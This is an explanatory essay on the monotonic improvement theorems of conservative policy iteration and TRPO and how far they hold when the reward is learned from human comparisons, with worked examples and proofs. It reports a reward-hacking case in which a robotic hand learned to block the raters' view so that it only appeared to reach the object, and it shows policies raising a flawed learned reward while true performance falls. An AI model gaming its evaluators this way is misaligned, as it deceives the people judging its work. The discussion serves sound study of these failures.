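# Monotonic improvement guarantees of conservative policy iteration and TRPO under a learned reward

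## Policies, returns and rewards learned from judgements

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning algorithms do not guarantee that the next update will help rather than hurt. Two well-known exceptions are conservative policy iteration, which Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002, and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015). Each has a theorem guaranteeing monotonic improvement, meaning that the expected total reward never falls from one update to the next, provided that every update is small enough and the algorithm has exact values for how good each action is under the program's current behaviour.

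Those theorems apply to whatever reward function the algorithm receives. Schulman and colleagues tested TRPO on simulated walkers and Atari games, where the reward function was part of the task. In language model training, the reward function is often a second neural network fitted to human judgements of quality, and that network can be wrong. Working out how much of the guarantee still holds requires following specific terms through the proofs, which first need some definitions.

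### Decision processes, with a two-state example

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ for the next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Its return is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

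$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The subscript matters, because one policy has different returns under different rewards.

In this example, a robot works in a parcel depot. At the *bench* it can sort a parcel, which earns a reward of 1 and keeps it there, or fetch a trolley, which earns 0 and takes it to the *yard*. Its only action in the yard is to bring the trolley back to the bench, which earns 1. The robot starts at the bench, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.5, and its policy at the bench is to choose each action with probability 0.5.

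The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return from starting in state $s$. For the robot, two equations fix it:

$$V(\text{bench}) = 0.5\,[1 + 0.5\,V(\text{bench})] + 0.5\,[0 + 0.5\,V(\text{yard})], \qquad V(\text{yard}) = 1 + 0.5\,V(\text{bench}).$$

The solution is 1.2 at the bench and 1.6 in the yard. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards. At the bench, sorting gives $1 + 0.5 \times 1.2 = 1.6$, and fetching gives $0 + 0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ measures how much more return an action gives than the policy's average from the same state. It is +0.4 for sorting and −0.4 for fetching, so the robot should sort more.

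The last definition is the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state-action pair:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The coin-tossing robot has 0.4 of its occupancy on sorting, 0.4 on fetching and 0.2 in the yard. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that the return is an average of rewards, weighted by occupancy. They scale the return by $1-\gamma$ to make the two equal. If the return is a plain discounted sum, it equals the average reward times $1/(1-\gamma)$. The robot's average reward is 0.6 and $1-\gamma$ is 0.5, so its return is again $0.6/0.5 = 1.2$.

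If the robot raises its probability of fetching from 0.5 to 0.6, the yard's share of its occupancy rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Changing its behaviour in one state therefore changes how often it visits another. This dependence makes an improvement theorem hard to prove, because the algorithm has data only from the states that the old policy visited.

### How far a policy has moved

Both theorems limit the size of an update, so they need a distance between the old and new distributions over actions. Two are in common use:

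$$D_{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|, \qquad D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any one event, and it lies between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to an event that has positive probability under $p$. It also depends on the order of its arguments. TRPO limits the divergence with the old policy first and the new policy second, while the usual penalty in language-model training puts the current policy first and a fixed reference second. The order makes little difference for small changes. When the robot's probability changes from 0.5 to 0.6, the two divergences are 0.0204 and 0.0201 nats.

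Pinsker's inequality connects the measures:

$$D_{TV}(p,q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

For the robot, the left side of Pinsker's inequality is 0.1 and the right side is 0.101, so the inequality can be very nearly exact. Schulman and colleagues use the weaker form $D_{TV}^2 \le D_{KL}$, which makes one constant twice as large as it needs to be. When the KL divergence is above 2 nats, the right side of Pinsker's inequality exceeds 1, so the inequality gives no information, because total variation is never more than 1. (The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, $D_{TV} \le \sqrt{1-e^{-D_{KL}}}$, stays below 1 at any finite divergence.) Total variation, unlike KL divergence, obeys the triangle inequality, so the total variation distance over a long series of updates is at most the sum of the distances of the single updates.

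### Fitting a reward to comparisons

When nobody can write the reward down as a formula, developers can learn one from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game, and asked which was better. In some domains people found comparing easier than giving absolute scores. For language models the items are usually two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt $x$. The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns a difference in score into a probability of preference:

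$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\hat R(x,y_1) - \hat R(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the learned reward $\hat R$ of one response is 1 higher than that of another, the predicted chance that a judge prefers it is 73%, and a difference of 2 raises this to 88%. The reward model is a network trained to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing $-\ln\sigma(\hat R(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \hat R(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over the dataset.

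Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore a convention. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to text, sets the mean score to 0 and the variance to 1 over responses from the model before reinforcement learning.

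That starting model is the initial policy, $\pi_0$, and it also supplies most of the evidence about the reward model. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps. The initial model generates examples for people to judge, developers fit the reward model to those judgements, and reinforcement learning then begins. Developers test the reward model on comparisons held back from the fitting, which usually come from the same pool because the later policies do not exist before training starts and nobody can label their output. A good test result is thus evidence that the reward model is accurate on the kind of response that $\pi_0$ tends to produce. Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of a reasonable proxy around this limit. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the state-action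 pairs that a base policy visits, but it may diverge arbitrarily on pairs which that policy seldom or never reaches.

The order is not fixed. Casper and colleagues add that developers often repeat the cycle, and Christiano and colleagues collected new comparisons from the current policy throughout training. But between rounds of labelling, the policy keeps changing while the reward model does not.

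Training the policy then needs nothing new. Once $\hat R$ supplies the scores, as Christiano and colleagues observe, what remains is a traditional reinforcement learning problem, and for their simulated robots they solved it with TRPO itself. Language-model developers usually add a reference penalty and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

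where the number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from $\pi_0$. One purpose of the penalty, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), is to keep the outputs from becoming too different from those that the reward model saw in training. It is easy to mix this up with a trust region. The reference penalty measures distance from a fixed starting point, whereas a trust region limits the distance from the policy one update ago and moves along with it.

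### One action or several hundred

A language model writes its response in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *CPGD* (2025), a paper on stabilizing language model training, names two ways to treat this writing as a decision process.

In the response-level MDP, the state is the prompt and the whole response is a single action, after which the episode ends. A problem with one decision followed by a reward is called a bandit problem. The action value is the reward, and the advantage of a response is its score minus the average score of the policy's responses to that prompt. Prompts come from a dataset regardless of how the model responds, so the distribution of states never shifts, and the part of the improvement bounds that accounts for such a shift disappears.

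*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes the token-level MDP in detail. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The learned reward arrives only with the last token. Each choice of token changes every later state, so changing the policy again shifts the distribution of states. Lambert reports that implementations usually set $\gamma = 1$, which makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ infinite, so a bound for this setting has to use the finite length of the response instead.

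In practice, developers mix the bandit and token-level formulations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, treats the environment as a bandit but applies the KL penalty at each token. Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that developers learn the reward as if for a bandit and then optimize token by token. The choice of formulation greatly affects what counts as a small step in the theorems, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Suppose an update moves the model by 0.01 nats per token. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation at each token is then at most about 0.07. Over a response of 300 tokens, the same update amounts to 3 nats, and the inequality no longer gives a limit below 1, the maximum possible total variation.

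### A guarantee on which reward?

Schulman and colleagues write that their idealized algorithm never decreases the "true objective", meaning the actual return rather than the local approximation that the algorithm maximizes. Both are computed from the supplied reward, and the proof does not address whether that reward expresses what the designers want.

In the depot example, suppose the judges liked seeing a robot wheel in a full trolley, so the learned reward is correct at the bench but assigns 5 instead of 1 to returning from the yard. The reward error, $e = \hat R - R$, is then 4 for returning from the yard and 0 elsewhere.

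| | True reward $R$ | Learned reward $\hat R$ |
|---|---|---|
| Return of the coin-tossing policy | 1.20 | 2.80 |
| Advantage of sorting | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| Advantage of fetching | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Return after fetching rises from 0.5 to 0.6 | 1.08 | 2.92 |

An algorithm given the learned reward $\hat R$ can increase the learned return, as its theorem guarantees, while the true return falls. Determining whether the theorems guarantee anything about the true reward, and under what conditions, requires distinguishing three kinds of error that discussions of "inaccurate rewards" tend to conflate.

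Estimation error arises because a real algorithm estimates advantages from a finite number of trials. The depot robot, for example, would get a noisy figure near +0.4 for fetching. More trials reduce the noise. The TRPO theorem assumes exact evaluation, meaning that the current policy's advantages under the given reward are known without error, whether or not that reward is correct. The +0.4 in the table is exact in this sense.

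Approximation error arises because the algorithm used in practice differs from the one in the proof. The theoretical penalty would make the steps very small, so Schulman and colleagues replaced it with a limit on KL divergence. Limiting the divergence at every state is impractical, so they limited the average across states instead. One could still run the version in the proof, at least on a small problem, but it would be slow.

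Neither remedy corrects errors in the learned reward. The robot still moves towards the yard when it knows the learned advantages perfectly, and a more cautious step, from 0.5 to 0.51, still lowers the true return, to 1.19. More comparisons can help, but it matters which policy they come from. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that even unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, together with unlimited reinforcement learning, may fail to produce the best policy. They assume that no setting of the reward model reproduces human preferences exactly, so the best fit on the initial policy's responses is generally not the best fit on a later policy's. If the reward model were flexible enough to match human preferences perfectly, the problem would vanish in the limit of infinite data, but it may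 remain with a finite dataset.

Reward error also includes mistakes in the judgements themselves. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment where people rated a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object instead of moving towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. Testing the reward on held-out comparisons from the same raters would not have exposed this, because those comparisons would contain the same mistakes.

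In the depot, a check would probably catch the error because the coin-tossing robot spends a fifth of its discounted time in the yard. If the initial policy instead fetched a trolley only once in a hundred decisions, the average reward error over its occupancy would be 0.02. That looks very good, but the advantage of fetching would be +0.99 under the learned reward and −0.99 under the true one.

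## The conservative policy iteration bound

Policy iteration is the classical method for solving a Markov decision process. It computes the action values of the current policy, then builds a new policy that is greedy with respect to those values, meaning that it takes the highest-valued action in every state. It then repeats both steps. When the values are exact, each new policy is at least as good as the last. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, started from what goes wrong when the values are approximate, for instance because they are estimated by regression.

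Suppose the estimated value of every state is within $\varepsilon_V$ of the true value. A greedy policy compares actions by adding the immediate reward to $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. It can overrate the action it picks by $\gamma\varepsilon_V$ and underrate a better one by the same amount, so its choice can be worse than the old policy's by $2\gamma\varepsilon_V$. The mistake can recur at every time step, and the discounted total gives

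$$V_{\pi'}(s) \ge V_\pi(s) - \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon_V}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the possible loss is 18 times the error, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 198 times. In the depot, suppose the robot undervalues the bench by slightly more than 0.8 and overvalues the yard by the same amount. Fetching then looks better than sorting, so the greedy robot fetches every time, and its return falls from 1.20 to 0.67. According to *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021), in practice the policy typically improves quickly for a few iterations, then stalls or oscillates.

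### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford's lemma expresses the difference in return between two policies through the old policy's advantages alone. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$,

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d_{\tilde\pi}}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big],$$

where $J$ and $A_\pi$ use the same reward function, whichever that is.

The proof uses the fact that the advantage of an action is the expected value of $R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma V_\pi(s_{t+1}) - V_\pi(s_t)$. If we multiply this by $\gamma^t and sum along a trajectory of $\tilde\pi$, the rewards add up to the return of $\tilde\pi$. Each $+\gamma^{t+1}V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ cancels the $-\gamma^{t+1}V_\pi(s_{t+1})$ of the next step, leaving only $-V_\pi(s_0)$, whose average over starting states is $-J(\pi)$. The discounted sum of advantages therefore equals $J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi)$, and it is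 also $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average advantage over the occupancy measure.

We can check the lemma on the depot robot. If the robot switches from choosing by coin toss to always sorting, it spends all its time at the bench, where sorting has an advantage of 0.4. The lemma gives a gain of $0.4/0.5 = 0.8$, which matches the rise in return from 1.2 to 2.0.

With exact values the lemma also shows why greedy updates are safe. A greedy policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state, so the average is at least zero whichever states the policy visits. The harder case is a candidate $\pi'$ that is better in most states and worse in some. The lemma then needs the occupancy of the new policy, which nobody has before running it. What the algorithm can measure is the policy advantage, which keeps the old policy's states:

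$$\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid s)}\big[A_\pi(s,a)\big],$$

with $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of discounted time in state $s$, whatever the action. For the sorting robot it is $0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.32$, which would predict a gain of 0.64 instead of the actual 0.8. That error is harmless, but a candidate that steers towards the states where it performs badly can have a positive policy advantage and a lower return.

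### The mixture update and its bound

Kakade and Langford's remedy is to adopt only a fraction $\alpha$ of the candidate:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s) + \alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

This amounts to tossing a biased coin at every time step. With probability $\alpha$ the action comes from $\pi'$, and otherwise from $\pi$. Write $g(s)$ for the expected advantage of $\pi'$ in state $s$, and let $\varepsilon = \max_s |g(s)|$ be its largest size in any state. Their Theorem 4.1 states that for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

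$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi') - \frac{2\alpha\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The proof starts in a single state. A policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero, so the part of the mixture that comes from $\pi$ contributes nothing, and the expected advantage of $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is $\alpha g(s)$. By the performance difference lemma, the gain is then

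$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) = \alpha\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[g(s_t)\big].$$

The states in this sum are those of the new policy, and the coin makes it possible to compare them with the old ones. With probability $(1-\alpha)^t$ the coin has picked $\pi$ at every step before time $t$, and in that case $s_t$ has exactly the distribution it would have had under $\pi$. With the remaining probability, $\rho_t = 1-(1-\alpha)^t$, the new policy has deviated at least once and could be anywhere. In the worst case it has missed states where $g = +\varepsilon$ and landed in states where $g = -\varepsilon$, which costs $2\varepsilon$. Therefore

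$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{new}}}[g(s_t)] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s_t)] - 2\rho_t\varepsilon.$$

Summing over time turns the first part into $\alpha\,\mathbb{A}_\pi(\pi')/(1-\gamma)$. The second part becomes

$$2\alpha\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}\right) = \frac{2\alpha^2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))},$$

and taking out the factor $\alpha/(1-\gamma)$ gives the theorem.

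The benefit is linear in $\alpha$ because it requires only one deviation, in which the robot follows $\pi'$ in a familiar state. The harm requires an earlier deviation that brings the robot to an unfamiliar state and a second deviation there, where $\pi'$ has a bad advantage. For small $\alpha$, each deviation has probability proportional to $\alpha$, so the penalty is proportional to $\alpha^2$. A candidate with a positive policy advantage therefore always improves the return if the step is small enough.

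Here is the bound for the depot robot as it moves from tossing a coin towards always sorting, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.4.

| $\alpha$ | Linear term | Guaranteed gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 | 0.128 | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.320 | 0.053 | 0.356 |
| 1 | 0.640 | −0.160 | 0.800 |

The guarantee is pessimistic, more so for larger steps, and at $\alpha = 1$ it does not rule out a loss. Kakade and Langford say, without giving the example, that the bound is exact for all $\alpha$ in a two-state problem. If so, improving the formula requires more information about the problem than $\mathbb{A}$ and $\varepsilon$.

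### The best step

An algorithm that does not know $\varepsilon$ can replace it with the largest value it could have. Kakade and Langford assume rewards between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$, and they multiply every return, value and advantage by $1-\gamma$. In these normalized units returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and no advantage is larger than $R_{\max}$ in size. The theorem keeps its form, since both sides shrink by the same factor. Putting $R_{\max}$ for $\varepsilon$, 1 for the $\gamma$ in the numerator and $1-\gamma$ for the denominator of the penalty weakens the bound to

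$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\left(\mathbb{A} - \frac{2\alpha R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This is a downward parabola in $\alpha$. It peaks at

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{A}}{4R_{\max}}, \qquad\text{where the guaranteed gain is}\qquad \frac{\mathbb{A}^2}{8R_{\max}}.$$

With $R_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and a policy advantage of 0.1, the best step is $\alpha = 0.1 \times 0.1/4 = 0.0025$, so the new policy follows the candidate in one decision out of 400. The guaranteed gain is $0.01/8 = 0.00125$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.0125 in ordinary discounted units, where the maximum is 10. Halving the policy advantage would quarter the guaranteed gain, so progress slows as the policy improves and the remaining advantages shrink.

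For the depot robot, the formula gives a step of 0.02. Theorem 4.1 with the actual $\varepsilon$ would give about 0.29, and the best step is in fact 1. The formula's step is so small mostly because $\varepsilon$ is unknown.

### The algorithm and its stopping test

The full algorithm needs a subroutine that proposes candidates. Kakade and Langford call it an approximate greedy policy chooser. Given the current policy, it must return a $\pi'$ whose policy advantage is within a tolerance $\varepsilon_G$ of the largest that any policy could have. (They use the plain letter $\varepsilon$ for this tolerance too, as well as for $\varepsilon_V$.) The loop is:

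1. Call the chooser to obtain $\pi'$.
2. Estimate the policy advantage of $\pi'$ by sampling, to within $\varepsilon_G/3$.
3. If the estimate $\hat{\mathbb{A}}$ is below $2\varepsilon_G/3$, stop and return $\pi$.
4. Otherwise mix in $\pi'$ with step $\alpha = (1-\gamma)(\hat{\mathbb{A}} - \varepsilon_G/3)/(4R_{\max})$ and return to step 1.

For one sample in step 2, the agent follows $\pi$ and halts at each time step with probability $1-\gamma$, so the state where it halts is a draw from $d_\pi$. There it takes an action chosen uniformly at random, then follows $\pi$ again to estimate that action's value. The sample is this estimate multiplied by $\pi'(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)$ and by the number of actions. The number of trajectories needed grows with the square of the number of actions and with $(R_{\max}/\varepsilon_G)^2$. This is manageable with two actions, but a language model's actions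 are tens of thousands of tokens, so uniform sampling would be infeasible and one would have to draw actions from the policies themselves.

If the estimated policy advantage is at least $2\varepsilon_G/3$ and is off by at most $\varepsilon_G/3$, the true policy advantage is at least $\varepsilon_G/3$, and the update gains at least $\varepsilon_G^2/(72R_{\max})$. Returns cannot exceed $R_{\max}$, so the algorithm must stop within $72R_{\max}^2/\varepsilon_G^2$ calls to the chooser. When it stops, the candidate's policy advantage is below $\varepsilon_G$. Since the candidate's advantage is within $\varepsilon_G$ of the largest achievable, no policy has an advantage of $2\varepsilon_G$ or more. These guarantees hold with probability at least $1-\delta$, where the user sets $\delta$ and a smaller value requires more samples. With $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is 7,200 calls at $\varepsilon_G = 0.1$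 and 72 million at $\varepsilon_G = 0.001$.

Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, finds the prescribed step so small that the algorithm as written is very slow. He suggests searching for a good $\alpha$ at each update or fixing it at a value such as 0.1, and a fixed $\alpha$ did best on average in his small simulations. This gives up the tested guarantee, although Scherrer expects, without proving it, that a sufficiently small fixed $\alpha$ keeps the improvement monotonic.

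### Where the agent starts

The guarantee also depends on where the trajectories begin. To help the agent explore, Kakade and Langford let it restart from a distribution $\mu$ chosen by the designer, which can differ from the task's own starting distribution $D$. In one of their examples, a chain of 50 states where two of the three actions lead away from the goal, a policy that acts at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal. Until then, an algorithm that learns only from its own trajectories has nothing to improve on. In another example, with two states, following the gradient of the return shifts the policy so strongly towards one state that the share of time spent in the other falls from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$. Learning in the rarely visited state nearly stops, and the average reward plateaus for millions of steps.

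Restarting from a more even spread of states, $\mu$, avoids this, but then only the return from $\mu$ is guaranteed to rise with every update. Kakade and Langford conclude that, in general, it is not possible for every update to improve the return from $D$ as well. They suggest giving $D$ some weight in $\mu$, which makes joint improvement possible but not guaranteed. If $\mu$ equals $D$, the monotonic guarantee covers the return that matters, but the final policy may be poor, because the average advantage over the states it visits can be small even when there are large advantages in states it seldom reaches.

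For the policy at the end, they prove in normalized units that

$$J_D(\pi^*) - J_D(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon_G}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d_{\pi^*,D}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy and $d_{\pi^*,D}$ is its distribution of states when it starts from $D$. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the performance difference lemma. The other arises because the restarts alone guarantee only that the policy's share of time in a state is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$. If $\mu$ gives probability 0.001 to a state where the optimal policy spends half its time, the ratio is 500. Even with a perfect match, where the ratio is 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_G = 0.001$ leave a possible gap of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

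Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, nevertheless rates this guarantee highly. The corresponding bounds for greedy updates involve a mismatch over every sequence of policies the agent might follow, and that mismatch can be infinite when the one above is finite. However, for an error $\epsilon$ per iteration, conservative policy iteration needs a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for greedy updates.

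### Which errors it tolerates

The bound on a greedy update depends on the largest error in any state, which is very hard to control when there are many states. Conservative policy iteration has a much weaker requirement. Kakade and Langford show that fitting the advantages with an average error below $\varepsilon_G/2$ is enough for a valid chooser. This average is over the states that the current policy visits, using the largest error over actions in each state. The fit may be badly wrong in rarely visited states, because a small step limits how often the updated policy reaches them and then acts on the inaccurate fit.

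*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) contains a version of the bound that makes the chooser's shortfall explicit. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ordinary discounted returns, it comes to

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\Big(\max_{\tilde\pi}\mathbb{A}_\pi(\tilde\pi) - \varepsilon_G\Big) - \frac{2\alpha^2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

The step size multiplies both the policy chooser's error and the improvement. The paper contrasts this with its own method, whose updates are unconstrained and so do not scale the improvement down.

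The algorithm also tolerates sampling noise, because the margin of $\varepsilon_G/3$ covers both this noise and the small bias from cutting trajectories off after a finite time. An unlucky batch of samples can still make the algorithm accept a bad candidate, but the probability that this happens at any point in the run is at most $\delta$.

These errors are all deviations from $A_\pi$ under the supplied reward, so the sampled test in step 2 cannot detect an error in the reward itself. With the depot robot's learned reward, the best candidate policy is to fetch every time. Its exact normalized policy advantage is +0.16, the largest reward $R_{\max}$ is 5, and the prescribed step is 0.004. Taking this step raises the learned return from 2.800 to 2.803, as guaranteed, but lowers the true return from 1.200 to 1.197.

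### Larger steps with Safe Policy Iteration

Conservative policy iteration is slow largely because it assumes the worst about $\varepsilon$ and about how much the candidate differs from the current policy. Metelli and colleagues measure both. Let $L$ be the sum of absolute differences between the action probabilities of $\pi'$ and $\pi$, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits, and let $S$ be the gap between the largest and the smallest value of $g(s)$ over all states. Their bound for the mixture update is

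$$J(\pi_{\text{new}}) - J(\pi) \ge \frac{\alpha\,\mathbb{A}}{1-\gamma} - \frac{\alpha^2\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,L\,S.$$

Their derivation does not use the coin. Changing the policy shifts the state distribution by at most $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ in total absolute difference. This shift hurts only if $g$ differs between the states that lose visits and those that gain them, so the bound uses the gap $S$ instead of the largest value. The best step is now $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{A}/(\gamma L S)$, capped at 1.

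For the depot robot, $L$ is 0.8 and $S$ is 0.4, so the best step is 1 and the robot may switch to sorting at once, with a guaranteed gain of 0.32. The older formula allowed a step of 0.02, with a guaranteed gain of 0.0064 in the same units. Metelli and colleagues prove that their guarantee is never worse than the original one. It is much better when the candidate resembles the current policy or when its expected advantages are similar across states. However, the guarantee requires values for $L$ and $S$, and $S$ is hard to estimate in a large problem because it is still an extreme over all states.

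Metelli and colleagues show that, with exact values and a positive probability of visiting every state, the gap to the optimal policy shrinks at least as fast as $1/N$ after $N$ updates. If there is only one optimal policy, Safe Policy Iteration reaches it in finitely many steps, whereas the original algorithm only approaches it because its $\alpha$ always stays below 1. They acknowledge that both rates are slow compared with plain policy iteration, which closes the gap exponentially fast. The full greedy step is always safe with exact values, so smaller steps are worthwhile only when the candidate policy is unreliable.

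### When the value estimates are systematically wrong

In large problems, the value estimates come from a restricted family of functions, such as neural networks of a given size. If the family does not contain the true values, no amount of data makes the estimates exact. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, argue that the guarantees of conservative policy iteration often fail in this setting, because the theory relies on accurate values for essentially every state and action. Kakade and Langford require less than this. Their test uses sampled returns and would reject a candidate with a negative policy advantage, however the chooser arrived at it. The criticism does apply to implementations that skip the test and estimate the policy advantage from the fitted values.

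Eshwar and colleagues change how the algorithm estimates values. They accept an estimate $f(s,a)$ only if, for every state and action, it is at most the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected $f$ at the next step. Replacing $f$ with that right-hand side then never lowers it, and repeating the replacement converges to the true action values, so $f$ never overestimates them. They also require $f$ to be at least as large as the previous iteration's estimate everywhere, and they choose the remaining candidate farthest from that estimate. This gives a lower bound on the policy's performance that never decreases between iterations.

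Eshwar and colleagues' conservative variant adds a mixture step and a guarantee for every update, but the guarantee compares the new policy's return with the floor. Suppose the current policy earns 10 and the floor is 7. An update with a guaranteed margin of 0.5 ensures a return of at least 7.5, so the return could still fall from 10 to 8. They acknowledge that a comparison with the current policy's actual return would be preferable, but that return is unknown under function approximation. They also note that the method can get stuck when the family of functions contains no acceptable improvement.

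They tested the idea on an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, using 75 random features to represent the values. Conservative policy iteration and Safe Policy Iteration estimated the true returns very closely, but their policies were worse than those of the new method with plain greedy updates. The greedy version also did best on average in a 50-state chain with sparse rewards. Its conservative variant was competitive on both problems, but its results varied more between runs on the inventory problem. Both problems are small and have a known model. A neural-network version for simulated robots replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, and its estimates mostly stayed below the returns.

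### Faster convergence, and the cost of storing mixtures

Kakade and Langford choose each step to maximize that update's guaranteed gain. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Sherman, Koren and Mansour, 2025) shows that this is a poor choice for the run as a whole. The paper identifies conservative policy iteration as a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to optimize a smooth function over a limited set of points. Frank–Wolfe approximates the function linearly at the current point, finds the best point in the set under that approximation, and moves part of the way there. Here the points are policies, the policy advantage supplies the linear approximation, and the chooser finds the best point.

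The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe then applies. Getting within $\epsilon$ of the best available policy takes a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ if the steps are chosen greedily, or to $1/\epsilon$ if they shrink roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ counts the updates. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, these factors are 10,000 and 100, but the constants multiplying them can be large, since they include $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. The result requires that a policy with little first-order improvement left also be close to the best in its class. Sherman and colleagues estimated the constant in this condition while running a related algorithm on four small control tasks and games, and it stayed moderate.

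The faster schedule fixes the step sizes in advance, regardless of the measured policy advantage. The theorem bounds the gap remaining after $K$ updates but does not guarantee that each update raises the return. Someone who wants monotonic improvement, for example because the policy is in use while it learns, would still need the smaller steps.

Under either schedule, the policy after 1,000 updates is a weighted blend of the initial policy and 1,000 candidates. If each candidate is a neural network, the algorithm has to store all of them, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their action probabilities. Sherman and colleagues propose training a single network to imitate the blend after each update, so that at most two networks are in memory at a time. Their bound for this version includes a fitting-error term that grows with the number of updates. TRPO avoids the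 blend by using a bound that holds for any two policies that are close enough, whether or not one is a mixture.

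## The TRPO bound and the algorithm used in practice

Schulman and colleagues replaced the mixing weight in Kakade and Langford's bound with a distance between the old and new policies, so that the bound would cover updates that are not mixtures.

### A bound for any two policies

The bound concerns the surrogate objective, an estimate of the new policy's return built from the policy advantage:

$$L_\pi(\tilde\pi) = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{A}_\pi(\tilde\pi).$$

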